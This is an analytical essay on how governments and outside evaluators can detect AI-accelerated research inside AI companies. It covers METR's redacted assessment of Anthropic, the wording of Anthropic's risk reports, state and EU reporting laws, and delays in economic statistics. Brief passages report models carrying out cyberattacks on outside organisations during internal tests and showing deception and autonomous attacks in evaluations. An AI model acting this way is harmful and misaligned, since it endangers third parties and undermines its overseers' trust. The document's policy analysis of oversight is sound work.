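Outsiders can miss progress in unreleased models such as Model 2. On Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Someone who knew only the first two scores would have seen no progress. The public learned of Model 2 from the August report, about a month after the report's 15 July cutoff.

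On a broader measure, the hidden lead was small. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two unreleased models on METR's graph with public models of the same date. The unreleased models were ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. However, the same delay before release hides more capability when progress is faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is accelerating a developer's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

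METR's access had limits. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the growth of scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

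| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Alternative assumptions about how difficult the tasks are give a much wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

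The 1.4 figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more.

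A doubling in the pace of AI progress may conceal a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress without extra computing power requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate but weak evidence, since people judge their own productivity poorly. The calculation suggests that AI could transform work inside a laboratory well before its models' scores change dramatically.

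Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its findings, but not what the missing evidence was. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

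### What public models showed

From public models alone, outsiders could infer a single jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models made that reading less plausible because they continued the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had given the lower figure in an earlier system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Outsiders therefore had evidence of an acceleration before METR's report, but could more easily dismiss it.

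Even with the unreleased models included, the graph does not establish what happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently.

A different objection concerns the cause of the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to METR that OpenAI's pace of progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate then, but it did so similarly in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply benefited later from large-scale training in reasoning. If so, the doubling might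 be a one-off change, whereas automating AI research could keep accelerating progress.

This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts more with METR's judgment that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, and the reasons for that judgment are redacted. Outsiders lack the evidence that would best explain the change of pace they can see in public data.

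Earlier hints were also hard to interpret. A thread shared by wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card in which all the company's tests of AI research were close to saturation and the heaviest users reported a median twofold gain in productivity. A reader replied that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that the combined revenue of leading companies was growing faster each year, but largely because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, made up a rising share of the total.

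### How much of the thirteen months was secrecy?

Secrecy caused only part of the delay between October 2025 and November 2026, because a change in the pace of progress takes time to show up even in complete data. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. Three months after the change, a model would then be only 3.4 points above the old trend, which is about the size of Epoch's later correction to its score for GPT-6 Astra.

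According to Anthropic's August risk report, the company privately estimated that in mid-July, nine months after the acceleration began, AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of just under two. METR published a similar estimate less than four months later. So for perhaps about a third of the thirteen-month delay, Anthropic knew about the speedup and the public did not. That share would be larger if the company had reached a similar estimate before July.

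An independent evaluator with 11 weeks of access needed much of that time for its assessment. Without that assessment, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account or wait for more public models. Even the 13 months that passed in this case would have used up most of the warning time for a government that needs 18 months to prepare.

### The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report

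Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to its research, and AI research automation is a plausible cause. An acceleration that came only from buying more chips would not count.

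In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold, and that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

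METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold of two. The uncertainty was so large that 1.97 was practically the same result as 2.03, which would have been above the threshold.

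In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed the company's February report and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it (METR, 2026).

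At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet it. The next day, it announced in another filing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the last two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the 10 November filing rests on the company's overall progress and the models it expects to build.

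The announcement came almost four months after the date on which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so it can give earlier warning than a test based only on past acceleration. But this makes outsiders depend even more on the company, because they cannot see the forecasts behind its decision.

### How forecasters responded

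METR's findings surprised several people who follow AI progress closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and argued that people should have given more weight to what company staff had been saying.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel,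 moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

The AI Futures Project's main evidence was the estimated speed-up at one company. Cotra, who did not see METR's unredacted report, also used that estimate to argue for much shorter timelines. Counting these reactions as separate confirmations of METR's result would be the mistake of false confirmation that Grabo described. The reactions show how much one disclosure can change informed opinion, and therefore how much outsiders had been missing, but they add little evidence that the disclosure is right.

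### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

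DeepMind and Anthropic may both be right, since one company can accelerate while another does not. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that possibility. But the two companies used different internal measures, and outsiders can't analyze both sets of data the same way. DeepMind's account also became less clear within weeks. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

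An acceleration at only one company is stronger evidence for the weapon-like hypothesis than an acceleration at every company, because the one company could pull away from its rivals. But if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and then caught up, as one would expect if methods spread between companies. METR's evidence is also mostly about well-specified tasks. Fast progress on those is compatible with the general-purpose hypothesis if firms and armies still take years to change how they work.

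### What limits secrecy?

Companies find it hard to keep a powerful model entirely secret. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was part of a new tier of models, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. Accidents can also expose a model. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks on outside organisations during internal tests.

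Staff who leave can warn the public, but they usually disclose opinions rather than measurements. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). Outsiders learned that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but not how fast the models were improving. Executives' statements have the same weakness. On 12 September, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

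Companies sometimes publish internal data voluntarily. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Companies that sell shares to the public have to make more formal disclosures, because they must tell investors about important risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as showing that AI that improves AI is central to the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. But filings reveal only what a company and its lawyers consider important to investors, and a company that stays private does not have to make them.

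Companies also face commercial pressure to release their models. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, about 13 years of revenue at that rate. It can't meet those commitments without selling access to good models. But it can sell good models while withholding its best one, as it did when it released Mythos 5.1 and held back Model 2. The incentive to release a model also weakens if it becomes more valuable for internal research than as a product.

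These limits are weakest for a project that a government runs or takes over. It would have no customers to satisfy or shares to sell, and it could prosecute staff who leaked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A state seeking a decisive advantage would have little reason to give outsiders similar access.

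## What can governments see inside AI companies?

Governments can learn a fair amount about AI models that companies are about to release, but much less about models that companies use only internally. They have four main ways to find out what an AI company can do:

- **Mandatory reports.** A law requires the company to send officials certain information, on a schedule or after an event such as an accident.
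- **Voluntary testing.** The company lets government experts test a model, usually shortly before release.
- **Employee-like access.** Outside evaluators interview staff and examine internal data, and may use internal models, much as an employee would.
- **Intelligence collection.** A spy agency gets information without the company's consent, for instance from an informant or by breaking into its computers.

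### What US federal agencies can see

US federal agencies briefly had a right to information about models still in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to report their security measures and safety test results. The requirement applied from the start of training, so it could cover a model that never reached customers. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025 (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

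Since then the federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary testing scheme. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models the scheme covers. Developers may consult the government about models under development. The law firm Pillsbury says the government may then get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

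Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework's rules by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal their contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News (2026) reported that the rules were still unpublished on 10 September. Only companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August learned the details. The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. A test of a model's hacking ability could detect one of the capabilities that might give a state subnuclear dominance, but it would not show whether AI was speeding up a company's research or could help to find submarines.

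The government can exert strong influence over companies even when their cooperation is nominally voluntary. 高 reports that in June an export-control directive forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a national security risk. But a developer can still use a model for research while keeping it from customers, and officials cannot act on a model they don't know about.

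### The American and British testing centres

The main civilian body for testing new models is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

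The centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has. The institute was still publishing in the summer, when it warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests.

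Because of the halt to publication, Congress, allied governments and outside researchers know less and cannot check what the White House concludes, though the White House itself may still know as much as before. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

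Unlike federal law, state laws in the US now require AI companies to report regularly on the risks of internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York then replaced much of its own bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law. In the European Union, companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

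| Rules | What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
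| EU Code of Practice | Report on the model's abilities, risks and uses | Before the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office | Mostly indirectly |
| US voluntary scheme | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | Only if the developer chooses to discuss them |

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. But only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year have to report on internal use. A laboratory that sold nothing and relied on investors' money would be exempt from this reporting, however powerful its models. Such a laboratory could matter a great deal if AI is weapon-like, because without customers it could keep its best model for itself.

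The reports also cover only a narrow set of dangers. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company whose AI had doubled the pace of its research would not have to report this unless the speedup affected the company's assessment of one of those risks. Both laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the reports would reveal little about a military project.

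The summaries are confidential. The public sees a report only when a company "deploys" a model, which both laws define as making it available to others. SB 53 lets California pass accident reports and employee warnings to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly allows officials to share the summaries with other government bodies, so from 2027 New York officials could use them to warn the federal government.

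Companies must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. The EU deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But most of these reports follow actual harm, so a model that quietly gave its owner a large advantage might never cause a reportable incident.

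The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more useful disclosures. A company must describe how it has used a model to develop other models. It must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how more advanced models may differ. Separately, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office sees the document containing this estimate unredacted.

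These answers could reveal that a stronger internal model exists, but the main report is due only before a model goes on the market. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Act also exempts a company's own model from the rules for general-purpose models if the company uses it only for internal processes, those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. Whether research on the next model meets those conditions could be disputed, since that model may later become a product.

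### Is SB 53 working?

SB 53 has been law for little more than a year. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published safety plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by importance. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

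The study describes the law's approach as "trust but verify": companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. In practice, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, objects that officials have no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, staff tips and their own suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. It requires companies to send documents and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives no state office the power to inspect or test a model.

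The law also protects employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI was doing most of the research might not qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

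### Access like an employee's

Outsiders with employee-like access can answer questions that a company would not think, or want, to address in a report. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best-documented example, but METR is a private organisation that worked by invitation.

The EU Code requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. This helps evaluators find abilities that safeguards hide from ordinary users, but the requirement does not cover a stronger model that the company has not released. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but only if the Act covers that model.

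Several groups want to make independent checks routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organisations complained in a letter to the US Senate that lawmakers have no meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. They asked for compulsory, independent audits, and for closer examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. Anthropic also supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation, 高 reports, while Google has proposed that an independent body verify voluntary audits, with industry support and federal oversight.

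### Why release is the wrong trigger

If a decisive advantage comes from using AI internally, a rule tied to release will give warning too late or not at all. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before selected organisations did. Under the later federal scheme, the 30-day window would have opened 12 days after staff got the model. It would never have opened for Model 2, which Anthropic did not intend to release.

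Release is a sensible trigger for safeguards against other dangers, because criminals usually can't misuse a model until they have access to it, and everyone can agree on when a company starts selling it. But for AI research automation, the relevant date is when the model starts doing a large share of the research. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues more generally that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

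In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, explains that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in development while a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers. Because the rule would apply to development rather than products, it could reveal that development was speeding up even if a company released nothing.

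AI self-improvement is hard to define, however. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, a sceptical review of proposals to pause it, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system would count, and whether it would if the agent also ran experiments and selected the best results. This is a more serious problem for a ban, which needs a line between legal and illegal work, than for disclosure, because a company can report how much of each kind of work AI does without anyone deciding which kinds count as self-improvement. Lorica finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before companies use them to build their successors, but asks who would set the standard.

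Even frequent reports would leave gaps. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost 80% between two quarterly reports. Anthropic privately estimated in mid-July that AI had nearly doubled its pace of progress. If a rule had required quarterly reports of such estimates, officials might not have received this one until mid-October, three weeks before METR published a similar figure.

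Congress could strengthen these rules or weaken them. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements. Another Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unless the federal law had its own rule on internal use, companies might no longer have to send the confidential summaries that California now requires.

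### What can a rival government see?

A rival government can test released models and read companies' published safety plans, share-sale filings and statements by former staff. It has no right to see the confidential state reports or the classified American tests. To learn about an unreleased model, it would need spies or information that the developer or its government chose to share. Intelligence agencies do not publish what they know about foreign AI projects, so outsiders can't judge how much warning these sources would give.

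Allies may see more than rivals do. If an American company follows the EU Code, EU officials receive its risk forecasts and six-month plans in writing, while the US federal government has no equivalent right to them. The EU must keep this information confidential. A company that stays out of the European market need not provide it, and these reporting rules probably would not apply to a project run by a government.

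Secrecy, including strong security around model weights, may stop a rival from stealing an advantage, but it can also keep the rival from learning whether the advantage exists. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a decisive American AI project. Silence from American companies would barely change this estimate, but a visit by the rival's inspectors could. Suppose the inspectors would find nothing alarming in 95% of cases where there is no such project, and in 20% of cases where there is one, because it might be hidden. A clean inspection would then lower the rival's estimate to about 5%.

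The leading country might therefore gain from being inspected, since a less frightened rival is less likely to attack. But if the inspectors found something alarming, the probability would rise to 80%. A country close to a decisive advantage would then have a strong reason to refuse inspection. Refusal would prove little, because countries that are not close to one also want to protect commercial and military secrets. The deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues propose has the same difficulty, since it depends on states seeing projects that their rivals have good reason to hide.

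### Objections to wider access

The most serious objection is that every additional person with access to model weights could leak or steal them, and a rival that obtained them would catch up at once. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing models on the company's premises without copying the weights. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reports that the June order also makes federal access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats. A written summary is less risky but harder to check.

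Even a summary can cause commercial harm if it helps competitors, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment for this reason. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from published documents if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Giving the full evidence to a few officials would protect it better than publishing it, but Congress, the public and foreign governments would then have to trust those officials.

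Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment took about half a working year of staff time. At that rate, reviewing four companies twice a year would take four or five working years, which even a centre with $10 million could probably afford. A review would take longer if the company resisted, and the government would have to recruit people AI companies can pay far more.

Closer ties to the White House could also politicise the findings. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the government might alter or suppress the American centre's results to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. In August five Democratic senators asked the White House how it judges models and questioned its basis for the export restrictions on Anthropic. Companies that fear arbitrary treatment have a reason to volunteer less information.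 If AI is weapon-like, a government could also use its access in a more dangerous way. It could learn of a decisive capability before anyone else and take control of it instead of warning others.

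## Why do economic statistics show AI's effects late?

Economic statistics show AI's effects late mainly because organisations take years to turn a new technology into extra output. Statisticians publish their first figures within weeks but keep revising them for years. Observers can use these public figures without any AI company's cooperation. The figures would quickly show explosive economic growth, but they are much worse at showing a modest gain in productivity and might never show a decisive military use of AI.

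### Four delays

A new AI ability has to pass through four delays before it shows up reliably in the statistics:

- From capability to adoption. A firm has to connect a model to its own systems, retrain staff and pay for each use. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, noted that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the switch took until the 1940s to finish.
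- From adoption to output. If programmers write code 10% faster but the code then waits for review, the firm's output may hardly change. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, give bottlenecks like this as one reason why experiments find gains from AI that national figures don't show.
- From output to first publication. In the United States this takes about a month.
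- From first publication to reliable revision. This can take anything from a few months to several years.

The first two delays are usually the longest, and a weapon could avoid much of both. One capable user can carry out a cyberattack, but productivity rises only after thousands of firms have changed how they work.

### The US calendar

| Statistic | First figure | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|
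| Gross domestic product (GDP) | About 4 weeks after the quarter ends | After about 8 weeks and 3 months, then in an annual update each September |
| Labour productivity (output per hour worked) | About 5 weeks after the quarter ends | After about 10 weeks, then as figures for output and hours change |
| Payroll employment | About a week after the month ends | Monthly, then an annual correction to the count for March |

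Monthly job figures come from a sample of employers, and once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects them using tax records that nearly all employers file. The correction for March 2025 came eleven months later, in February 2026, when the Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) cut the count by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. The average correction over the previous ten years was 0.2%. A preliminary check of March 2026 found a much smaller error of 79,000 jobs, and the final correction is due in February 2027.

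GDP estimates remain subject to revision for even longer. The September 2026 update reopened the estimates for every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the update was the first to use detailed tax returns for 2023, and those for 2024 were not yet available.

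Estimates of growth in the last quarter of 2025 show how much can change within a year:

| Date of estimate | Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 (forecast) | 3.7% |
| 20 February 2026 (first official figure) | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 0.5% |
| November 2026 | 0.2% |

The forecast is from Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The first official figure is from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), the July figure is from a bureau release on the following quarter, and the latest figure is from a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The bureau also revises figures upwards. It first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% four weeks later.

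### Productivity in the early 1990s, as seen later

Economists call the value of a statistic as published on a given date its data vintage. Comparing vintages shows what people could have known at the time. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) does this for average US labour productivity growth between 1989 and 1995:

| Data as of | Average annual growth, 1989–1995 |
|---|---|
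| September 1996 | 0.89% |
| February 2000 | 1.40% |
| June 2026 | 1.51% |

The 1996 figure missed about two-fifths of the growth that statisticians now think took place. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1996 that the official data did not yet show the gains from computers and communications. This argument helped his case for delaying a rise in interest rates.

Better data was only part of the reason for the change. In 1999 statisticians began to count software spending as investment, which adds to GDP, instead of as a running cost. Waiting for more survey data in 1996 would not have corrected the figure, because the definition of investment left out much of what computers had changed. Greenspan turned out to be right, but anyone who believes in a technology can say that the statistics are missing its benefits, even when it has none.

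### What the statistics miss

AI may be causing similar errors now. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that firms spend money on building their own models, datasets and ways of working with AI, and that accountants treat most of this spending as a running cost even though it creates lasting assets.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop producing and reorganise the firm's work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. In the second year, all 100 workers go back to production and make 110 units with the new system, so productivity seems to rise by 22%. If statisticians had counted the new system as 10 units of output in the year the firm built it, they would have recorded no change in the first year and a 10% rise in the second.

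The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with large gains to come, but they are equally compatible with AI that never produces them. The J-curve is a reason to ignore the early figures, not a reason for optimism.

Economic statistics can also be slow to reflect AI's effects on prices and quality. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and halves its fee. Its revenue from contracts also halves, and unless the official price index reflects the cut, statisticians will record half as much legal work even though clients receive the same contracts. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its product without raising the price, users save time but measured output may not change. Free services can also save people time without any sale for statisticians to record.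 The September 2026 update improved the price index for consumer software, but such corrections usually come after the product has changed.

Research inside AI companies may be the largest blind spot for an observer worried about weapon-like AI. According to Brookings, statistical agencies often value assets that a firm builds for itself at what they cost to build. If AI made a company's researchers ten times as productive on the same budget, this method would show no extra output until the results reached customers. National accounts also value most government services at cost, so a military system that could find every enemy submarine would add no more to GDP than a useless one that cost the same.

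### Why AI spending raises GDP

Spending on AI can also raise GDP before AI has proved useful. If a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion for the imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher. The increase would be the same if the finished data centre stood idle.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues estimated its contribution by combining software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes cancelled out much of the investment. Errors in measuring imports therefore affect this estimate. The government's third estimate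 of growth in the first quarter of 2026 was half a percentage point higher than its second, mainly because the second overestimated imports.

Investment can also raise labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment. Economists therefore look for the effects of better technology in total factor productivity (TFP), which measures output relative to both labour and capital. Adjusting TFP for utilisation also removes gains from working existing staff and machines harder.

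### The 2026 productivity dispute

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. Ma explains that the case rested on revised job figures, which lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and on a forecast of 3.7% growth in the fourth quarter. If output was growing strongly while employers hired so few people, each worker must have been producing more.

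The growth forecast was far too high. A drop in one quarter's annualised growth from 3.7% to 0.2% alone leaves GDP about 0.9% smaller at the end of the year. This weakens Brynjolfsson's case but does not refute it, because GDP includes government spending, which fell that quarter, while the usual productivity measures cover only business. In August, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* still put business productivity growth that quarter at an annual rate of 2.3%.

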